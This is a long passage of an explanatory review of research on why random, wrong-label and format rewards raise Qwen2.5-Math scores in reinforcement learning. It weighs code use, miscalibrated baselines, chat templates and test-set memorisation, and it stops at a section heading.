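Then they did the reverse, combining each reward with a ban on the word. The combined format rule, for example, rewarded an answer only if it contained a box and no Python. This rule no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If missing boxes had been the main problem, it should still have helped, unless the loss of code cancelled out the benefit. The result suggests that the format reward had worked largely by encouraging code.

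Wrong-label rewards, by contrast, improved the MATH-500 score as much with Python forbidden as before, though the gains on AMC and AIME shrank. The large MATH-500 gain therefore did not require code reasoning, and the model must have become much better at finishing prose solutions correctly. Rewards based on true answers also still helped without code.

Less repetition may explain why the prose answers improved. Shao and colleagues found that answers with code often avoid the repetition that Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to. They tried rewarding every answer except those that repeated a string more than ten times. This raised the MATH-500 and AMC scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models but helped the other models little or not at all.

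Wang and colleagues found that about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition. If all of those responses were wrong, and training made them right as often as the rest, the score would rise by about 12 points. This is a rough upper estimate, and it overlaps with the benefit of code, because switching to code also reduces repetition. Still, a model could gain a great deal from random rewards by repeating itself less, without getting better at mathematics.

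Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in over 90% of their answers but did better without it, although OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote only about ten answers without code. When Qwen2.5-7B improved in training, 94% of the gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. Format and wrong-label rewards alone lowered OLMo2-7B-SFT's score, but with Python forbidden they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. So a reward that ignores correctness, or even favours mistakes, can help a model outside the Qwen family if it also discourages a habit that lowers the model's accuracy.

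### Why wrong labels can help

Rewarding wrong answers may improve a model when the solutions behind them are mostly correct. The labels in this experiment were the model's own most common answers, and a common wrong answer often comes from such a solution. In the base-six problem, for example, if 4323 were the label, a solution that reached it would probably use the right method, repeated division by six, and get one digit wrong. Rewarding that solution would reinforce its many correct steps along with the error. Wang and colleagues' one-problem results fit this explanation, since a nearly correct label helped about as much as the correct one and a badly wrong label helped far less.

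Shao and colleagues also suggest that wrong labels act as a format reward. To match a label, the model has to finish its solution and state an answer that the checker can read. Suppose that 6 of 16 answers match the wrong label, 2 are correct, and 8 never reach a conclusion. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, which gives these advantages:

| Answers | Number | Reward | Advantage |
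|---|---|---|---|
| Match the wrong label | 6 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Correct | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Never reach a conclusion | 8 | 0 | −0.77 |

Training does some harm by making the two correct answers less probable. But it also makes the eight attempts that never reach an answer less probable, and six complete solutions more probable. If a model often fails to finish, learning to finish on these problems could help it on many others. The harm is also limited because the researchers kept only problems that the model usually got wrong, so there were fewer correct answers to discourage.

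Some of the labels may not have been wrong. Shao and colleagues note in their slides that a few were close to the correct answer or variants of it, which they attribute to the program that extracts answers. They don't say how many, so it is unclear how much this contributed.

The wrong-label reward may help a model choose between methods. It increased the use of code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which performed better with code, and reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B, which performed better without it. A possible reason is that a model's most common answer, even when wrong, usually comes from the method it carries out most consistently. The success of wrong labels is therefore easier to explain than the success of random rewards, and is weaker evidence that a model can improve without any information from its rewards.

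### What the gains say about capability

Shao and colleagues first presented these gains as support for elicitation, at least for RLVR at the scale of open-source projects. In their revised abstract, they still say that spurious rewards elicit "strong mathematical reasoning", although they also warn that the gains need not reflect real improvements in capability.

These statements are compatible if "capability" means what the model could do at its best. A model that could already solve a problem, and now does so more often, scores higher without gaining a new capability. Shao and colleagues take roughly this position in a summary for the ICML 2026 conference, explaining that making a useful behavior more common can raise scores without teaching new reasoning skills. They recommend that researchers run spurious rewards as a control when they test a new training method.

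Users would still benefit from a model that answers 71% of questions correctly instead of 49%, if the improvement carried over to new questions. The small gains on AIME 2025 are a reason to doubt that it did, but 30 very hard problems are a poor test of whether the model became more reliable on problems of ordinary difficulty.

Lambert thinks the results strongly support what he calls the elicitation theory of post-training, but he limits this claim to small-scale training. Each of the main runs took about a day on eight GPUs. In the Interconnects post, he says he expects reinforcement learning with far more compute to teach models new behaviours, and these short runs on random rewards are not evidence against that.

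## How far the gains depend on a badly measured starting score

The size of the gain from random rewards depends on the starting score. Shao and colleagues used a starting score of 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but other researchers have measured the same untrained model at 64.3%, 69.0% and 72.2%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025) that better prompts and sampling settings could produce much of the improvement that recent papers credit to reinforcement learning.

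### An audit of seven papers

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the one-problem study by Wang and colleagues, and three that reward a model's own confidence. They compared each paper's starting score with the developer's published score or with a standardised evaluation, and tried to guess the cause of any difference. They concluded that most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the published or standardised score for the untrained model.

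The standardised scores come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. The table applies them to *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem study. Scores are percentages on MATH-500, and gains are in percentage points.

| Training | Reported start | Standardised start | After training | Reported gain | Gain left |
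|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Majority vote, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| Wrong labels, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random rewards, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Format reward, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| One problem, 7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| One problem, 1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

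About half the gain from true answers remains, compared with less than a third of the gain from random rewards. The last row is less precise than the others because the 51.7% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

The complaints about the other five papers are similar, according to a second-hand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, the untrained model struggled with the answer format on GSM8K, and with boxed answers it scored higher than the trained model. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the trained model did not beat the base model's official score. For two more papers, the summary blames a low temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. It suspects mismatched settings in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

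Temperature is unlikely to explain the low starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wu and colleagues measured this model at 72.2% when it always took the most probable token and 68.5% when it sampled at a temperature of 0.7. With the official chat template, the scores were 50.6% and 48.8%. The template lowered the score by about 20 points, while sampling lowered it by less than four.

### Is the comparison fair?

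Alibaba's published scores come from few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples, while Hochlehnert and colleagues used zero-shot prompts, which contain none. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a few-shot score is not fully fair, but reply that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. This is a good answer to claims that training created a new ability, but a weaker one to Shao and colleagues, who were arguing that the ability was already there.

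A more serious weakness is that the audit subtracts scores from different test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained model's score, and the original gain would then shrink less than the table suggests. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers, which would let others test the base and trained models in the same way.

Shao and colleagues also took reasonable care in measuring the 49.4%. They used Alibaba's official system prompt for Qwen2.5-Math, following the default evaluation in a popular training framework. Two other teams measured 50.6% with the official template, so the score is reproducible, but it is a mistake to treat it as the limit of what the untrained model can do.

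### Why a chat template can lower a base model's score

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from MATH's training set. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when given a suitable template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question when prompted with the question alone, which is unusual for base models.

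The researchers then tested the two Qwen2.5-Math models with four prompts. The averages cover five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Official Qwen template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek's R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

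The R1 template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. The 7B model solved none of the 500 problems with this template, but 69% of them without any template. The scores at or near zero that *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports for Qwen2.5-Math models are therefore poor evidence of how much mathematics these models could do before training.

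Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining may explain this. Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in the data, and Liu and colleagues hypothesise that each answer directly followed its question. If so, a question without a template resembles the start of a pretraining document, and the model is likely to continue with a solution. A template adds markers and instructions that the model may rarely have seen in that position, which makes its predictions less reliable.

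Results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. Removing the template raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 40.0% to 67.6% on MATH-500, but the instruction-tuned version, which had learned to use the template, rose only from 72.2% to 72.8%. But a bare question is not a better prompt for every base model, since Llama3.1-8B scored 1.6% with one.

### Training back to the score without a template

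When Wu and colleagues repeated the spurious-reward experiments, they added the untrained model's score of 72.2% to their graphs for comparison. They found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain came from adapting to the template, as its score with the template only converged to the score it already had without the template.

The results in *Spurious Rewards* look much the same against this starting score. Training with random rewards ends 1.4 points below 72.2%, and training with wrong labels ends 1.3 points above it. Both differences could be chance, since a score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Majority voting ends 4.3 points above the starting score, true answers 6.3 and one-problem training 7.0. Those gains may be real, but they are much smaller than the reported ones.

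Wu and colleagues' claim that the model was recalling answers depends on their separate memorisation tests. They also take the convergence as a sign of recall, but a bad template could obstruct reasoning just as easily as recall, so the convergence alone doesn't show which the model was doing.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. Its average scores began at about 8%, 24% and 33%, but with suitable training questions all three versions reached about 40%. The gain was therefore about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the template. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template first destroys some of the model's ability and reinforcement learning then rebuilds it.

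Recovering the lost accuracy took more varied data when the template suited the model badly. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions left the model less accurate than training on varied ones. With the Qwen template, the best result came from training on GSM8K's grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Grade-school problems can hardly have taught competition methods, so this is good evidence that training brought out mathematics the model already had. But before training, the model failed to use some of that mathematics only because of the template.

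### Placeholder text as a prompt

*Spurious Rewards* also tested a prompt that put the question in dummy text generated by the LaTeX command \lipsum. With this prompt, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 68.8% on MATH-500, 19.4 points more than with Alibaba's default. The dummy text also beat the forced Python opening and the prompts from *A Sober Look* and SimpleRL-Zoo, another reinforcement learning project.

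The score with the dummy text is almost the same as the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues measured with the question alone, so the dummy text may do less harm than the official prompt rather than help the model.

The team comes closest to answering the audit in its discussion of prompts. It agrees that papers report different starting scores because models are sensitive to prompts, which makes absolute scores harder to compare, and says that its own findings hold across several prompts. But the gain can hardly be equally large with all of them, because adding 21.4 points to a starting score of 68.8% would give about 90%, well above the 82.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

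### One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth about 3.3 points, so the gain from random rewards was only about three problems.

Sampling can easily produce a difference of that size. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score from one run to the next is

√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points.

Averaging ten runs reduces this to about 2.6 points. Real tests mix easy and hard problems, so the variation is usually somewhat smaller, but still large. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines which tokens the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on a 40-problem AMC test. The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

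Evaluation settings cause errors that more runs don't remove. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing how many unlikely tokens the model could choose from moved them by up to eight. Running one 1.5-billion-parameter model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to eight points. A seven-billion-parameter version of s1.1 scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another. Too low a limit on answer length lowers scores by cutting off solutions before they reach an answer. That may be why Liu and colleagues measured 69.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a template when they allowed 3,000 tokens, while Wu and colleagues measured 72.2% when they allowed 4,096.

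Evaluation programs also differ in how they find the answer in a response. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), a study of how answer format affects RLVR gains outside the training subject, describes a fallback in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code. If the correct answer is a letter from A to E and the usual extraction finds no such letter, the program looks for one in the response. A program without this rule could mark the same response wrong.

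*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that many comparisons give the trained and untrained models different budgets, and that training can turn abstentions into confident answers. A model that guesses where it used to abstain will score higher even if its reasoning is unchanged.

### What survived re-evaluation

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models with one evaluation program, settings tuned for each model, and repeated runs. Many of these models had started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. That starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, and reinforcement learning added little to it. One version, Open-RS3, had a reported score of 46.7% but scored 29.7% in the retest. DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, was the only version that clearly improved across the tests.

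Reinforcement learning did more for base models. These are average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three models that other teams trained from it with correct-answer rewards:

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

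The MATH-500 gains of 12 to 15 points are far too large to be noise, and a change of set-up cannot explain them because every model went through the same tests. This partly answers the objection to the audit's subtraction, at least for true rewards. *A Sober Look* understates these results when its abstract calls the improvements from reinforcement learning modest. On AIME 2025, however, the gains almost disappear, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the older tests. An exception is Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, rose from zero to 15.7% on AIME 2025, and beat the instruction-tuned version on every test except Minerva.

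Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions held up better. The seven-billion-parameter s1.1 scored 21.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3% for the instruction-tuned model it started from. On AIME 2024, its pass@10 (the share of problems solved within ten tries) rose by 13.5 points. DeepScaleR's pass@10 rose by only 0.2 points, although its pass@1 rose by 9.0. These results are consistent with DeepScaleR's training making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and with the worked solutions teaching s1.1 new ones. Ten tries on 30 problems are too few to establish this.

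### An ability hidden by the prompt

When a different prompt recovers the score without training, the untrained model could already produce the answers, which supports the claim that the ability came from earlier training. It also leaves no reason to think reinforcement learning did anything special, because deleting a template raised the score as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards.

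It also makes "latent" a less accurate description, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows this ability whenever it receives a bare question. The official template hid the ability, and random rewards may have done little more than teach the model to answer correctly despite that template.

When a better prompt raises a model's score, the additional correct answers could come from either reasoning or memory. A score that stays low across several prompts does not prove that the model lacks the skill, since a better prompt might still exist. A fair estimate of what training adds would require testing the trained and untrained models in the same set-up, each with the prompt that suits it best, on problems that neither has seen.

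## Whether Qwen had already seen the test questions

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could still have memorized the correct MATH-500 answers it gives without a chat template. The MATH problems date from 2021, and public code repositories contain copies of such tests with official solutions. Wu and colleagues checked for memorization by giving the model only the beginnings of test questions and letting it write the rest.

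### Finishing a question from its opening words

The researchers gave each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question as plain text and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They recorded whether the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly and whether its continuation contained the correct final answer.

One AIME 2024 problem asks how many triples of nonnegative whole numbers add up to 300 and satisfy a longer equation whose right-hand side is 6,000,000. Given a prompt that stopped just before these two conditions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B supplied both with the right totals, which nobody could have guessed from the opening words. It then proposed a Python search and gave the output as 601, which is correct. The model ran no code, and a full search would cover 45,451 triples, so it probably remembered the answer as well as the question.

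The table shows results, in percent, for prompts containing 60% of each question. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 problems and came out after Qwen2.5.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers correctly | Same model, given full question | Llama3.1-8B completes question | Llama3.1-8B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 72.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
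| AMC | 42.2 | 43.4 | 53.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 0 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Qwen completes many questions from MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, which were all public before its release, and none from the two newer tests. Minerva was public too, but Qwen completes almost none of it. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern at lower rates, completing 21.2% of questions on MATH-500 and 33.7% on AMC.

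Llama's low answer scores are less informative because Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly even with the full questions. The instruction-tuned version is a better comparison, with 43.6% of the full questions correct and 15.0% of the shortened ones, about a third as many. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered about three-quarters as many shortened questions correctly as full ones.

### Remembering a question and remembering its answer

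Once a model has completed a question, it can try to solve it as if it had received the whole question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly. If it solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get 39.4% of all the questions right without remembering any answers. The other 14 points could come from remembered answers, from questions that it completed almost exactly, or from questions whose missing words did not matter.

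In one of the printed MATH-500 examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to work out the answer in the ordinary way. The question asks for the number of divisors of an expression involving *a* and *b*, two different primes greater than 2. The model filled in the expression from memory, simplified it to 2*ab*, and correctly counted eight divisors. It may have memorized this solution too, but each step follows from the one before.

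The AIME 2024 results separate the two kinds of memory more clearly. Given 80% of each question, the model completed 17 of the 30 exactly but answered only four correctly. It also answered four correctly with the full questions and four with only 40% of the text. If these were the same four problems, the model probably remembered their answers. Either way, it completed at least 13 questions exactly that it didn't answer correctly.

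On AMC, by contrast, the model answered 36 of the 83 problems when given only the first 40% of each question, compared with 44 when given the full questions. Memory of the questions could therefore account for most of its AMC score, whether or not it also remembered the answers.

### False alarms and missed memories

A model can sometimes finish a question it has never seen because the ending is predictable. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) measured how often this happens by running the completion test on seven open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), with AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 problems as controls. Given the first 80% of each control question, the models completed 8.6% of the questions exactly, often because only a short request such as "Find m+n" was missing. Given the first 40% or 60%, they completed none.

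This supports the 54.6% figure, which comes from a 60% cut and exact matching. It also explains why both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B completed 5% of LiveMathBench questions after an 80% cut. Looser scoring is less reliable. When Anand counted near matches at the 60% cut, between half and three-quarters of the apparently memorized questions had eight or fewer words missing.

Because a model can sometimes guess how a question ends without having seen it, Anand also compared models from different families on the same questions. He counted a question only if one model came close to the true ending and models from other families typically did not. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met this condition on 11.4% of MATH-500 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 5.8%, while no other model exceeded 1.6%. Evidence of memorization specific to Qwen2.5 therefore remains under this stricter test, although Anand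 did not test any base models.

The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's solutions. That model completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 questions exactly, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes more than half. Later training can evidently stop a model from reproducing questions it has seen, but the model may still benefit from having seen them.

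Anand's search of OLMo 2's training data is harder to reconcile with the contamination explanation. He searched for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 question that was long enough, and found matches for 183 of 346 questions (53%). With 25 words, which are very unlikely to match by chance, he found matches for 77 of 219 (35%). In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the base model OLMo2-7B improved with rewards for correct answers but not with spurious rewards. If its pretraining or mid-training included these test questions, then training on test questions is not enough to make random rewards work.

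Contamination could still explain the results if Qwen saw the questions more often or with better solutions. OLMo 2 fails the completion test, so the relevant difference may be how well each model memorized the questions. But this is a narrower claim than saying that Qwen was contaminated and the comparison models were clean.

### Qwen3 and other newer models

Qwen3, the next generation of Alibaba's models, remembers the old tests too. Wu and colleagues found that its base models complete more MATH-500 questions as they get larger, and that the versions with further training complete far fewer:

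| Size | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 billion | 43.6% | 7.4% |

None of the six models completed an AIME 2025 question from 60% of its text. Anand found little evidence of memorization in Qwen3, but he tested only versions trained beyond the base model, so his results agree with the right-hand column. Audits of released chat models may therefore underestimate how much their base models memorized.

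A different method suggests that memorisation is less specific to Qwen. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a detector called CoDeC, which counts a question as memorised if putting other questions from the same test in front of it makes its text less predictable to the model. On MATH, CoDeC counted 45.9% of questions as memorised for Qwen3-4B, 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct.

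The detector produces false alarms. It gave 14.9% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text predates MATH. But the Llama score is far above that and slightly above Qwen's, so it is unsafe to assume that Llama models never saw these questions.

### Arithmetic that nobody had written before

Showing that Qwen remembers test questions doesn't show that memory explains its gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that Qwen could not have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It repeatedly joins two expressions by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, until the result contains the chosen number of operations. This is one five-step problem:

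18² ÷ (34/8) + 89/4 − (49/9) × (56/4) + 62² = 3866.26307189542

The researchers generated 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 steps. They trained on 700 of the five-step problems and kept 300 for validation, then did the same with the ten-step problems.

An ordinary checker would reject almost every answer to such problems. The model would rarely earn a reward, and the researchers warn that this makes training unstable and prone to diverge. For the correct-reward condition, they therefore gave partial credit. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the true answer and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is:

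r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1)

The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the true answer. For the problem above, an answer of 3866 scores about 0.87, and 3800 still scores about 0.49 because it is within 2% of the true answer.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily at both lengths. It passed the best-of-16 score, the highest reward among 16 answers that the untrained model gave to each problem. Correct rewards therefore did more than teach the model to give the best of 16 answers every time, although the untrained model might have produced better answers in several hundred tries.

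Random rewards made training unstable and at best brought small, unsteady gains, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewards for the model's own most common wrong answers did no better. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers in general, quickly destroyed the model's performance.

Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not reach its best-of-16 score even with correct rewards, and spurious rewards made it worse. Wu and colleagues accept that Qwen is stronger at mathematics. But because random rewards did not improve Qwen's results on the new arithmetic problems, they reject this strength as the explanation for its gains on MATH-500 and conclude that contamination was the main cause.

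### Does the arithmetic test isolate memory?

Besides being new, RandomCalculation depends more on accurate arithmetic than MATH-500 does. Its problems require many exact operations on long decimals, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. A MATH-500 problem more often depends on finding a method, after which the arithmetic may be easy. Random rewards could make a model choose its best method more often, as they did with code reasoning, without making its arithmetic more accurate. They would then help on MATH-500 but not on RandomCalculation, even if Qwen had never seen either benchmark.

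The rewards are not comparable either. The correct reward depends on how close each answer is, while the coin-toss reward is only ever 1 or 0. A plain reward for right answers, with no partial credit, was enough on MATH-500, but the researchers expected it to fail on RandomCalculation. Training on RandomCalculation with that plain reward would have been a useful control, because if it also failed, the failure of the coin-toss reward would be only weak evidence of memorization.

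The arithmetic result is stronger evidence against the claim that random rewards improve mathematical ability in general than against Shao and colleagues' argument. They argued that the rewards bring out particular habits the model learned in pretraining, which does not require a general improvement.

Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 but only 0.25 on both sets of arithmetic problems. They take the high overlap as a sign of recall. But answers to long sums consist largely of digits, and one early change alters most of what follows, so less overlap is to be expected there anyway. (Their further argument, from the probabilities of individual tokens, depends on how GRPO limits its updates.)

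Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion with results from other models. They gave random rewards to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions. Without GRPO's usual clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well be contaminated, did not gain as much. This suggests that a model's strength matters and that the effect is not confined to Qwen. The results are weaker evidence against memorization, because MATH-500 is an old test and the Llama model may have learned from similar problems.

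### Looking for the memory inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues tried to find where Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrieves remembered answers. They tested the model on six benchmarks before and after training it on spurious rewards. Scores changed most on MATH-500 and Minerva, so they treated these as contaminated. They used LiveMathBench, where the score rose only slightly, as a clean control.

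They called a question "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This label is circular, because it would also apply to a question that the model had learned to solve by reasoning.

The model has 28 layers. Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. A separate measure of how much parts of each layer affect the final prediction peaked at layers 21 and 22. They propose that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a stored answer, and that later layers adapt the signal so that the model can use it.

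They then undid the training of the MLPs in selected layers by restoring the original weights. Researchers often describe MLPs as the part of each layer that stores knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the "leaked" questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| After spurious training | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Before spurious training | 78% | 50% |

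Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed more of the gain than restoring layers 21 and 22, and neither change much affected accuracy on questions that the model had always answered correctly. But the last row is hard to reconcile with the definition of a leaked question, which implies that the untrained model got all these questions wrong. Its accuracy should therefore be near zero, but it is 78% on MATH-500. A different prompt or a new set of samples may explain this. Either way, the untrained model could already solve most of the questions, so its later success on them need not mean that training gave it new access to memorized answers.

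The researchers also changed the activity of selected neurons while the model was answering. At layer 18, turning ten neurons down lowered accuracy on the contaminated tests by 3.8 points, and turning them up raised it by 4.4. However, the researchers had chosen these neurons partly because the neurons favoured tokens in the correct answer, so amplifying them could make a correct answer more likely whether or not the model had memorised it. But the changes had no consistent effect on LiveMathBench, which is some evidence for the memory explanation.

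A more selective version intervened only when a detector at layer 19 classified a question as leaked. Of the 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, it intervened on 79, and the model then got 19 wrong again. In this experiment, the suspected neurons therefore account for only about 15% of the 128 improvements. The same method never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The detector clearly distinguishes these tests from MATH-500, though it may be responding to their style or difficulty.

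### A sum that came out wrong and a test that nobody recited

The printed answers include good examples of both reasoning and recall. One MATH-500 question asks for *a* + *b* when the solution to −4 < 2(*x* − 1) < 8 has the form *a* < *x* < *b*. In the run that Yan and colleagues describe as successful retrieval, the model worked out −1 < *x* < 5 and added the ends to get 4. In the failed run, it wrote a program that didn't add 1 to the upper limit, and so got 3. The printed working looks like a correct calculation in the first run and a careless mistake in the second. The internal signals for "4" in the failed run might reflect a remembered answer, but 4 was also the uncorrected upper limit.

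The model's answer for an infinite sum of fractions built from Fibonacci numbers looks much more like recall. With the selected neurons turned up, the model predicted a running total that reached 2.519 after 20 terms and was still rising. It then concluded that the sum approaches 2, which is correct but contradicts the totals it had predicted.

Minerva is a larger problem for the theory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 questions exactly in the 60% test, yet Yan and colleagues treat Minerva as contaminated because spurious training raised its score. In partial defence, Anand notes that a typical Minerva question has 22 words missing after a 60% cut, compared with 11 for MATH-500, so exact completion is harder. The model might also remember the substance of a question without its wording.

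However, without independent evidence that Qwen had seen the Minerva questions, Qwen's gain on Minerva could equally show that spurious rewards help on questions the model does not remember. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered the Minerva score more than the MATH-500 score, so those layers may support whatever spurious training improves, including ordinary problem-solving.

Comparisons with other models give the theory some support. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the correct MATH-500 answers became more predictable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the full text became less predictable. For Llama3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, both the answers and the full text became less predictable, and neither model showed the pattern across layers. But neither model improved much under spurious rewards, so the pattern may accompany any improvement, whether or not the improvement comes from memory.

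The evidence that Qwen3-8B had already seen the test questions is mixed. Its score rose sharply under incorrect rewards, and it completed partial questions as a contaminated model would. One internal measure rose and fell across its layers as in Qwen2.5-Math, peaking at layer 33. But copying signals between the trained and untrained versions gave results more like those for Llama and OLMo. The main text of *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes the same contamination pattern in both Qwen models, but its appendices describe a considerably weaker effect in Qwen3-8B.

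### Spurious rewards on new problems

Written problems published after a model's release are a better test than random arithmetic because they require skills similar to those needed for the old tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, notes that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, but still describes the explanation as an open question.

Yan and colleagues found that accuracy on the same LiveMathBench questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this small gain to better formatting and latent ability rather than memory. Random rewards also improved OLMo models' performance on synthetic problems, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that leaked questions cannot fully explain these gains.

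Both new tests are much harder than MATH-500. Wu and colleagues measured untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 68.5% on MATH-500, 9.5% on LiveMathBench and 6.9% on AIME 2025, using 16 sampled answers per question and no template. Tests this hard contain few problems the model can nearly solve, so a habit that helps it finish such problems has little effect on its score. New problems matched to MATH-500 in difficulty and style would be a fairer test of latent skill, and the model still could not have memorized the answers.

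## How a random reward can change a model at all

Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Even if the model already had a latent skill or remembered answers, it is unclear how random rewards could bring out either. They favour no answer over any other, so their effects should cancel out over a long run. Shao and colleagues attribute the rise to a bias in GRPO itself, but Chen and colleagues tested that explanation and rejected it.

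### Why the coin tosses should cancel

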